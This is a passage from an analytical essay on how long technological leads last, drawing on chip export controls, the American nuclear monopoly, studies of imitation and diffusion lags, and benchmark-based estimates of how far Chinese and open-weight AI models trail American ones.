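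One reason for the difference is that software is easy to copy. An AI developer that learns of a better training method can try it on the computers it already has, but a chipmaker that learns how TSMC prints a layer may need a machine that nobody will sell it. The supplier of that machine depends on other suppliers, and China has to catch up with all of them. Stanciuc quotes the analyst Lin Qingyuan as saying that even the DUV effort requires thousands of vendors and customers to move together.

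Chipmakers also learn more slowly than AI developers, who can test an idea on a small model in days. If a wafer takes three months to go through the factory, engineers who change an early step may have to wait most of that time to see the effect on finished chips. They can run only a few such trials one after another in a year, although they can run several at once and test some steps separately. A new factory takes years to build.

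These reasons suggest that a lead in AI models would last longer if it came to depend on hardware that rivals could not get. They also suggest that leads in chipmaking could shrink if AI made engineers much faster at finding the right settings. AI would help less with the time spent waiting for wafers to be processed, since designing better experiments does not make each wafer faster to process.

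### Whether export controls lengthen the lead

One argument that export controls work is that China has spent heavily on chips without catching up. Its government spent about $142 billion on the industry between 2014 and 2023, compared with $39 billion in the United States, according to a study by Scott Kennedy reported by Tom's Hardware. Kennedy calls the result at the leading edge a "disruptive failure." People involved in the EUV project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China for years and held back Huawei's production. Before the controls, Huawei did not need a Chinese factory for its best chips. Ahmad and Wagner note that it was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, and it lost access to TSMC in late 2020.

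Critics answer that the controls created a market for Chinese equipment. An essay in American Affairs argues that without them, China's chipmakers would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools, because they had to compete with companies that used the best ones. Toolmakers need chipmakers as customers to improve their tools, since many faults only show up in a working factory. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Ahmad and Wagner add that the Chinese government has made SMIC license its advanced processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, so sanctions on SMIC alone will have less effect. British censorship in 1899 similarly persuaded Germany to pay for its own telegraph cables.

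Both sides are probably right, but about different periods. Controls lengthen the lag at first, because a ban takes effect at once while a substitute takes years, and they may shorten the leader's tenure later. The balance also differs by machine. China could buy hundreds of DUV machines before the rules tightened, keep its factories busy and test domestic machines alongside the imported ones, but it never had a working EUV production line to learn from. China was already spending heavily before 2019, so the controls can't explain all of its effort.

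A lag of five to ten years would be long enough to carry out many plans for turning a lead into lasting power. But the United States and its allies have a monopoly only on a cheaper way to make better chips, and China can make up for some of the missing computing power by using more chips and more electricity. The controls have raised China's costs and caused delays, but they have not stopped its AI companies.

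ASML's customers in China still depend on it to maintain the machines they already own. DUV machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML's staff often do the work. AEI wants the United States and the Netherlands to end this service. That would hurt SMIC's output much sooner than a ban on new sales would, but it would also give SMIC a stronger reason to buy from Yuliangsheng.

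## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had an atomic bomb. This monopoly was more complete than TSMC's lead in chips, since a Chinese chip that is five years behind TSMC's still works. The bomb is not a general-purpose technology, because most of the economy has no use for it, but it is the clearest case of one country having an overwhelming weapon to itself, and we can date the period to the day. Many advocates of an AI race also have this comparison in mind. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything) works only if superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons and shifts the balance of power at once. If it improved armies gradually, other states could keep up.

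### The lag for each kind of bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949. These were fission bombs, which split atoms of uranium or plutonium. Thermonuclear (hydrogen) bombs also fuse light atoms and can be far more powerful. How long the Soviet Union lagged in building one depends on which Soviet bomb counts as its first.

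| Weapon | First American test | Soviet test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years and 6 weeks |
| Thermonuclear, any design | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| Thermonuclear, full-scale | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |

The American hydrogen device of 1952 was the size of a small building and about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted*. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) points out that the first Soviet one was much weaker, but an aircraft could drop it. The Soviet bomb of 1955 was similar in design to the American device.

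### What the spies passed on

The most useful Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, which would make a simple plutonium bomb go off too early and fizzle. Los Alamos solved this with implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium very quickly. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test and learned of the problem from Fuchs. He also gave them a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions, and they copied the design. According to a 1995 article in The New York Review of Books, they still had to check everything themselves because they could not be sure Fuchs was reliable.

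At least three other people spied at Los Alamos, but Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, judges that they mattered much less than Fuchs. David Greenglass, a machinist, knew the shapes of some explosive charges, and Seborer, a technician, knew the electronics that fired the detonators. Fuchs was a senior theorist who understood implosion thoroughly and had also worked on uranium enrichment.

Most estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union fall between six months and two years. In 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission put it at one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told an interviewer it was one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. The historian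 David Holloway's estimate is a little higher. He thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of his book. Without espionage, then, the American monopoly might have lasted five to seven years.

Some of the people who made these estimates were not neutral. Some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed most of the credit for the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, and his fellow physicist Smirnov rejected that claim in *The Khariton version*. Yet Carr quotes Khariton as saying that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs. The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon* reports a biographer's judgment that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet project. This judgment is compatible with the information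 having saved the Soviets a year or two, because most of the work was in producing the plutonium.

The Soviet Union caught up faster on the hydrogen bomb than it had on the fission bomb, even though Fuchs had attended only one meeting about the hydrogen bomb and the ideas he passed on were misleading. It was probably faster because it now had the laboratories, reactors and trained people.

### The uranium shortage and the American forecasts

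General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, also tried to create a chokepoint by secretly buying up 97 percent of the world's known uranium, by the count in Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. This slowed the Soviet project. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which saved them about a year on their first experimental reactor. In 1946 they discovered large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. The chokepoint failed because uranium had only seemed rare, as few people had looked for it before the war.

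Most American forecasts put the first Soviet bomb too late. In the autumn of 1945, Groves gave figures from five to twenty years. The physicist Leo Szilard said six years, and two of his colleagues wrote in 1946 that it would take five. In September 1948, the CIA estimated that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the probable date was mid-1953. The Soviets tested their bomb in August 1949. This was late by their own schedule, because the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had first promised a bomb for 1947.

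Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer monopoly. Groves knew about the uranium and the huge factories a bomb required, and he rightly saw these as the main obstacles. But he underestimated what Stalin would do to overcome them, such as using prison labor and stripping factories from Eastern Europe. Many forecasters also kept saying a Soviet bomb was "five years" away as the years went by. American leaders therefore had no reliable idea of how much time they had left, and most thought they had more than they did.

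### Few bombs and a large Soviet army

According to Carnegie Quarterly, the United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. Its bombers also needed bases within range. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the first American plan for a war with the Soviet Union, which relied on airfields in Britain, Egypt and India. Planners expected atomic bombing to do most of the damage, but the country would mobilize for an invasion in case bombing was not enough.

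In 1949 a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not break the population's will and might strengthen it. Meanwhile the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. Someone would then have had to liberate Europe and occupy the largest country in the world, only a few years after a war that had left Americans eager to bring their soldiers home.

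The United States could have used the bomb as a threat without going to war. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Truman expected the bomb to bring a great geopolitical advantage, but his government never worked out how to use it to win concessions. Stalin did not think an American attack was likely in the next few years, and he knew from the spy Klaus Fuchs how few bombs there were. He decided that the best way to deny the Americans any benefit was to look unafraid, so Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Eastern Europe, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. These moves hurt him by helping to persuade Western countries to form NATO, but the monopoly did not force him to give up territory or stop his bomb project.

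### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. An international agency would manage the dangerous activities and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

Stalin suspected that the plan would make the American monopoly permanent. He had some reason to, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own program and admit inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge to make more. He also objected to the lack of a veto, which he found unacceptable, but The New York Review of Books, following Holloway, argues that he would have refused even with one. Holloway doubts that telling Stalin about the bomb before Hiroshima would have changed his position, since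 he would still have wanted his own. The plan would have turned a temporary American lead into a lasting arrangement, though under an international agency, and it needed Soviet consent.

### Preventive war and what Bertrand Russell said

Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could threaten them, just as some strategists now discuss sabotaging a rival's AI project. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" In 1947 a board reviewing atomic tests in the Pacific recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs passed this on to Truman as a political decision for him to make, and preventive war never became policy.

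Two of the best-known calls for preventive war came only after the Soviet test. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, lost his post for recommending it in an interview. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace."

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is the most famous supposed advocate of preventive war, but people often misreport his position. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 when Russell proposed pressing the Soviet Union to accept international control of nuclear weapons. In public he usually proposed an ultimatum in which the West would go to war if Moscow refused to join an alliance with such controls. In December 1947 he said he was inclined to think that the Russians would give way. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell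 and Preventive War*, calls Russell's position conditional preventive war and finds no statement in which he called for an immediate attack without conditions.

Russell went furthest in a private letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*. He no longer expected the Russians to yield without war, and he thought war would be worthwhile even if Western Europe were lost "for centuries." But he also passed on military strategists' advice that the West should wait a few years, because neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet stop a Soviet advance to the English Channel.

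In November 1948, answering a question at Westminster School in London, Bertrand Russell said that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in," he would prefer war before the Soviet Union had the bomb to either war afterward or submission. Some listeners took this as a call to attack, but a week later he denied that it was. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against communism, he left out the condition and replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996).

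### Whether time, means or will was lacking

One explanation is that four years was too short to exploit the monopoly. The stockpile more than quadrupled between 1947 and 1948, and Russell's strategists expected the West to be stronger in a few years. If the United States needed ten years to build enough bombs and bombers and rearm Western Europe, the Soviet Union built its own bomb before that work could be finished.

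American superiority outlasted the first Soviet test because the Soviet Union did not yet have an arsenal. Gordin writes that the Soviet government kept its test quiet partly for fear that the Americans would attack before it had a stockpile. In April 1950, while such an attack was still a real danger, the American strategy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war. It described a surprise attack as repugnant to many Americans and expressed doubt that victory would produce a stable world. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further, concluding that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought dominance achievable or safe. This is evidence against the idea that a few more years of monopoly would have been enough to secure dominance, though from 1949 on any president also had to fear Soviet retaliation.

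The other explanation is that the United States lacked the means or the will. The small stockpile and the 1949 study are evidence that it lacked the means. Truman's memoirs are evidence that it lacked the will. He wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that later ideas about deterrence influenced Truman's account, so the memoirs are an imperfect guide to his thinking in the 1940s. Still, he did not adopt preventive war when his advisers presented it to him. The Federation of American Scientists similarly judges that the West was not inclined to exploit its opportunity.

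The United States' lack of means to conquer the Soviet Union is hard to separate from its lack of will. A government intent on conquest would have kept making bombs as fast as it could after 1945 and kept most of its army mobilized, so the shortage of bombs was partly a result of the lack of will. The shortage also weakened the will, since it is easier to renounce a war that looks long and ruinous. By Bostrom's definition, a country can have a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it. The United States probably did not have one in 1949, although it might have built one if it had tried from the start. We therefore can't infer from Truman's restraint what a government would do if it could take lasting power quickly and with little loss.

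A single case cannot show which of the explanations is right, because the short monopoly, the small arsenal and the reluctant government all occurred together. We would need to see a longer monopoly under the same government, or the same four years under a different one, such as Stalin's, which might have used them very differently. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, notes that policymakers want direct lessons from nuclear history, while good historians stress uncertainty and context. Part of the context here is that most American leaders expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, so they had less reason to hurry than a leader who knew a rival was a few months behind.

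## Studies that compare many technologies

Historians are more likely to write about a monopoly that lasted a long time, so famous cases such as the American nuclear monopoly, Britain's telegraph cables and the Bell System are poor evidence of how long a typical lead lasts. Short monopolies, such as a company's ten months as the only seller of a new detergent, are rarely the subject of a book.

Suppose that out of 100 technological leads, 90 last two years and 10 last thirty years. The average is 4.8 years. If historians write about all ten of the long leads but only nine of the short ones, the average lead in their books is almost 17 years. Studying only the companies that dominate in a given year has a similar effect, because each thirty-year lead is fifteen times as likely as each two-year lead to be under way that year.

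Famous cases show that long leads are possible, which matters for AI because a single long lead might be enough for someone to take lasting power. Learning how often long leads occur requires larger samples, preferably of cases that weren't chosen for how long the lead lasted. Several researchers have compiled larger samples, though most of these samples have biases of their own.

### How soon the first competitor enters

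Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, measured how many years passed between the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations in the United States and the entry of competitors. The average was almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They think the average fell mainly because knowledge and skills came to move more easily between firms, so the first firm lost its cost advantage sooner. Growing markets also attracted competitors.

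This sample still includes only products that turned out to be important. Poletti, Engelland and Ling, in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, tried to avoid that by reviewing every new product announcement in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1985 to 2004. They kept a product only if all three judged it new to the world, then searched newspapers and trade journals for the first imitation. Of 630 products, 423 were imitated. Among those, the first seller was the only one for an average of 321 days, and the longest lead was 625 days.

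The first study ends about when the second begins, but Agarwal and Gort's last figure is 3.4 years, while Poletti and colleagues' average for 1985 is 377 days. The choice of products makes a large difference. Poletti and colleagues suggest that the older sample leaned toward long leads because it included patented drugs but no food, drinks or cleaning products. Their own sample leans toward short leads, since nearly half of the imitated products were food, drinks, soap or cosmetics, and they left out drugs and cars because advance publicity made the launch dates hard to determine. The 321-day figure is probably too short for products like frontier AI models, which take far more research and capital than a new food or soap.

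The average also leaves out the one-third of products that nobody imitated. Many of these may have been failures that no rival wanted to copy, but some may have been lasting monopolies.

By 2004 the average lead had fallen to 171 days. Some of the final drop may be an artifact. If the search for imitators stopped at the end of 2004, a product launched that July could count as imitated only if a rival appeared within six months. But this would affect only the last two years or so, and the average had been below one year since 1993. The lead shrank by about eleven days a year. At that rate it would have reached zero in the early 2020s, so the decline must have slowed.

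A firm can stay in first place after a competitor arrives. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, went on sale in May 1979, and a rival called SuperCalc followed nine months later. According to Poletti and colleagues, SuperCalc was the better product, but computer makers were already selling VisiCalc with their machines. VisiCalc stayed on top for nearly four years, until Lotus 1-2-3 came out in January 1983 with graphics and a database as well as a spreadsheet.

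### How rivals find out and how long copying takes

A competitor that enters the market a year after the leader has usually been developing its product for more than a year. In the 1980s, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets got out. Within 12 to 18 months, rivals generally knew that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. The details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

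In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied the imitation of 48 new products by surveying firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing the original and took about 70 percent as long. These costs included building a plant and starting production as well as research. Costs varied widely, and in about one case in seven the imitator spent at least as much as the innovator, usually because the innovator had know-how that the imitator lacked, as TSMC does in chipmaking.

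Patents raised the cost of imitation by only about 11 percent in the median case, though by more for drugs. Rivals imitated about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Watt's condenser and Bell's telephone were unusual in that patents protected them for much longer.

Mansfield's two sets of results together give a rough idea of how long a lag to expect. Suppose a firm takes three years to develop a product. If a rival hears of the project after fifteen months, starts its own, and needs 70 percent of three years, or about twenty-five months, it finishes about four months after the leader's launch. If the rival can't start until the details leak out a year after the launch, it finishes about three years behind. The four-month lag is probably too short, since knowing that a project exists is less useful than having the finished product to take apart. Still, the lag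 can vary about ninefold depending on when the rival starts, even with equally good engineers.

Citations give another measure of how fast knowledge spreads. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how long American companies take to cite each other's work. The most common lag is 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's because a company has to learn of an idea, do something new with it and then publish the result. A rival that only wants to use the idea can skip the last two steps.

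### How often pioneers stay ahead

Marketing researchers used to think that the first company in a market had a large and lasting advantage. In a widely used database of American businesses, pioneers had an average market share of about 30 percent, well above that of later entrants. But the database covered only businesses that had survived, so pioneers that had gone bankrupt could not lower the average. It also relied on managers to say whether their own company had been a pioneer, so successful latecomers could raise the average by calling themselves pioneers.

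Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using publications from the time when each market began. They defined the pioneer as the first company to sell the product. Almost half of the pioneers had failed. The average pioneer had 10 percent of the market, and pioneers still led in only about one category in ten. Chux, for instance, was on sale years before Pampers, which many people think of as the first disposable diaper.

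The companies that did well were those leading when the market began to grow quickly. They entered an average of thirteen years after the pioneer, and many kept their lead for decades. So the study is evidence against an advantage from being first, but not against long-lasting leads. It also applies less well to AI than the failure rate might suggest, because many pioneers were small companies that could not afford to build a mass market, while the leading AI developers already have enormous budgets and hundreds of millions of customers.

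### Bostrom's table of technology races

Companies often have little reason to copy a rival's product, but two hostile governments may try very hard to match each other's weapons. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted and estimated how far ahead the leader was in each. His table also gives dates for other countries.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months | Third |
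|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
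| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

Bostrom calls the lags very approximate, and several depend on what counts as matching the leader. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb ends with the full-scale Soviet test of 1955, although the table lists the weaker bomb of 1953. The one-month lag for human spaceflight is the time between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute flight, which did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth ten months after Gagarin. Bostrom measures the missile lag from deployment. If he had measured it from the first long-range test flight, the Soviet Union would have been more than a year ahead.

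The lags also depend on which cases Bostrom chose. He picked technologies that both superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons, and both succeeded in all six. The table therefore leaves out the crewed Moon landing, which the Soviet Union attempted and gave up on, and stealth aircraft, which the United States had in service by 1983, more than thirty years before China did. If such cases were included, the longest lags would be measured in decades. But many people expect both sides to compete hard over AI, and Bostrom's cases are a reasonable sample of that kind of race.

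Grace asked her reading group how useful bombs and space projects were for thinking about AI. One member answered that space projects were mostly displays and that military technology was the better comparison. Counting only the four weapons raises the average lag from 26 months to 37.

The second country was usually much quicker than the third. The third country succeeded five to nine years after the first, except in human spaceflight, where China followed the Soviet Union after forty-two years. One of the five-to-nine-year cases is Britain's purchase of American Polaris missiles. Short lags between the two leaders therefore didn't mean that the technology was spreading quickly around the world. By contrast, among the consumer products in Poletti and colleagues' sample, when a third company entered at all, it came an average of only 115 days after the second.

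Bostrom adds in a note that the gap between the first two projects depends on how many projects are competing. Suppose that projects finish independently, at times that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. With two projects, the winner finishes on average thirteen or fourteen months before the other. With ten, it finishes on average six or seven months before the runner-up. The superpower races had only two serious contestants, so their gaps may be larger than we should expect in a field with more.

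All six technologies needed factories, rockets or reactors. Bostrom thought that mathematical inventions might be more like AI, and he gave the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics discovered two of its most important methods in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers working for the British government had known both since the early 1970s, but the public didn't learn this until years later. The academics were a few years behind even though they needed no special equipment. But they didn't know that anyone had already discovered the methods, and a rival that has heard of a discovery would probably catch up faster.

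### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long after its invention a technology came into use in each country. They had data on 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones, cars and personal computers, for 166 countries over two centuries. Records often didn't show when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from later growth. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so the bend in the curve of use over time indicates how long ago it arrived.

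Comin and Hobijn found that the average adoption lag was 45 years. The lag varied a lot between countries and technologies, and it was shorter for newer technologies. They also found that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

The 45-year average is much longer than most lags between superpowers or companies, mainly because it includes poor countries that could not afford the technology or had little use for it yet. Each lag is also counted from the invention, so even the country where a technology originated can have one. The average reflects how long much of the world waited for a technology, but is very little help in estimating how long the leader's strongest rival waited.

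A country that has a technology may still make little use of it. Comin and Mestieri's later study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), found that the adoption lags of poor and rich countries had converged over two centuries, but the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. If most of the benefit comes from intensive use, a country can stay much wealthier than others long after it has lost any monopoly.

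### Ding's comparison of three industrial revolutions

In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Jeffrey Ding (2021) argues that countries become great powers by getting general-purpose technologies into use across many of their industries, which takes decades. He contrasts this with what he calls the standard explanation, that a country rises by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. In his theory, the country that spreads these technologies best is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers and mechanics, even if other countries have better inventors.

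Ding compares the two explanations in three periods. In the first industrial revolution, cotton was Britain's leading new industry and grew very fast. But Ding argues that Britain's overall growth picked up later and more gradually than it would have if cotton profits had driven it. The timing fits better with the spread of iron machinery through many trades, and Britain had an unusually large supply of the skilled mechanics this required.

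In the second, around 1900, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States gained the most. American manufacturers had learned to make machines from interchangeable parts, and the method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained the mechanical engineers who put it into practice.

The third case is Japan, which failed to take the lead. From 1960 to 1990 its new industries grew faster than America's, and in the 1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips. By the standard explanation, Japan should have overtaken the United States. But in the 1990s its productivity stopped catching up with America's, while American businesses in every sector were adopting computers faster than Japanese ones. The United States was also training more computer scientists.

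If Ding is right, getting a technology first matters much less than people racing for it suppose. A country could be a year behind in the best AI models and still gain more from AI if its hospitals, factories and offices used it better. A leader would also need decades to turn its technology into economic power, and its rivals would have the same technology for most of that time.

Three cases are few for a theory of this kind, and each has other explanations. Ding considers two of these, military threats and differences between types of capitalism, and rejects both. But Japan's trouble in the 1990s also followed the collapse of its stock and property markets, which left its banks with many bad loans, and its working-age population had begun to shrink. Slow computerization may have been partly a result of the slump, since companies with falling profits buy fewer computers.

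Researchers also have some freedom in deciding which technologies count. Ding complains that scholars disagree about which industries were the leading ones, but they also disagree about which technologies were general-purpose. Economists usually name steam as the general-purpose technology of Britain's industrial revolution. Ding gives more weight to iron, which spread at the right time, whereas steam did little for British growth until after 1830. A theory is easier to confirm if its author can choose the technology after seeing when growth occurred.

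The two explanations are hard to separate in the American case too. The United States was ahead in using computers in the 1990s, but American companies also dominated processors and software. Leading an industry may help a country adopt that industry's products widely, because suppliers are nearby and many people already know how to use the products.

Ding's theory is about long-run economic growth, so it doesn't cover other ways a lead can give a country power. Britain could read its enemies' telegrams because it controlled the cables, and wider use of the telegraph in British shops would not have helped. The theory also assumes that people have to do the slow work of fitting a technology into each industry. If AI systems could do much of that work, the shortage of trained engineers would matter less, and AI might spread through an economy in years instead of decades. Changing laws, building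 equipment and persuading people to trust the results would still take time.

### Which of these lags come closest to a lag in AI

The studies give answers from a few months to half a century largely because they start and stop the clock at different events.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Gort | Launch to the first competitor's entry | 33 years around 1900, 3.4 years by 1967–86 |
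| Poletti and colleagues | Announcement to the first imitation | 321 days |
| Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner | Start of copying to sale of the copy | 70 percent of the original development time |
| Golder and Tellis | Whether the pioneer still leads | About one category in ten |
| Bostrom | First state's success to the second's | 1 to 60 months |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention to a country's first use | 45 years |
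| Ding | Rise of one great power past another | Decades |

Adoption lags are too long to indicate the lag between leading AI developers, because they average over countries that were never competing for the lead. The time until the first competitor enters can underestimate that lag, since an entrant counts even if its product is much worse, or overestimate it, if rivals were able to make the product but saw no profit in it.

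Bostrom's races and Mansfield's studies of imitation are the closest comparisons to AI, because in both a capable rival was trying to match something specific. Bostrom's cases resemble a contest between the United States and China, with governments willing to spend almost any amount, but their lags include the time it took to build reactors and rockets. Mansfield's resemble competition between AI companies, which hire each other's staff and study each other's products, but his figures include the time it took to build factories and are more than forty years old. Together, the two sources suggest a lag of between a few months and five years for a technology that needs new physical facilities. A rival that already had enough computer chips could probably catch up faster in AI, since it would have little left to build.

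Almost all of these figures start from a public event, such as a product launch or a bomb test. If a developer used a new model internally for six months before releasing it, its lead would be six months longer than the lag outsiders measured from the release. Its rivals might not know they were behind, just as the academics who reinvented public-key cryptography didn't know.

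## How far ahead the leading AI developers have been since 2023

Lags are easier to measure in AI than they were for telephones or atomic bombs, because developers release new models every few weeks and outsiders can run the same tests on all of them. Since late 2024, the best Chinese models have mostly been five to eight months behind the best American ones, and the top American companies have mostly been within three months of each other. These figures cover only models that companies have released, and they vary with the choice of tests.

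### How test scores become months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. One benchmark can't measure several years of progress, because the models of 2026 all score close to 100 percent on a test that was hard for those of 2023, and all earlier models would have failed a test that separates the best models of 2026.

The research organization Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. The method estimates one ability value for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The slope measures how quickly benchmark scores rise with ability. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were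 tested on both benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

To turn scores into a lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and looks up how long before then the best American model was at the same level, counting scores within one point as equal. It then averages the daily results. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops.

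### China and the United States, open and closed models

By this method, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the top model on the index was always American. The longest lag was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. The shortest was four months. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it outscored OpenAI's first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering), released a little over four months earlier.

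Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed and sell access. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since 2023. For January to May 2026, it puts the average at four months, an increase too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

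These lags are shorter than the seven months for China partly because some of the best open-weight models used to be American. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024, ten weeks after GPT-4o's release. The 2026 estimate also uses a lenient rule. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch's researchers re-estimated the index many times on random samples of the data, and they counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these runs. Requiring the open model to score higher in the main estimate would raise the average lag to six months.

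### The US government's tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about eight months behind the American frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose implied a lag of only two months.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to them before it saw the results. It also uses item response theory, but it applies the method to single tasks. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is

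*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, we would expect GPT-5.5 to succeed 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on published mathematics competitions, where both got nearly everything right. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to tests they know, so unpublished tests are better evidence of general ability. But nobody outside CAISI can check them, and CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to be ahead.

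The ECI is a useful check on CAISI because a private organization calculates it, mostly from other benchmarks. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150, and CAISI also found the two models similarly capable. The two organizations still report different lags for Chinese and open-weight models, partly because they count from different dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out more than eight months after GPT-5, but only five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first model that was clearly better than GPT-5. The longer figure is more relevant to whether a leader could exploit its lead, because it measures the time between the leader's release of a capability and the rival's.

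CAISI's method has other weaknesses. It gives each field equal weight, including mathematics, where the best models all score so high that the tests barely separate them. The scores also depend on how CAISI runs the tests. When it evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics questions, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

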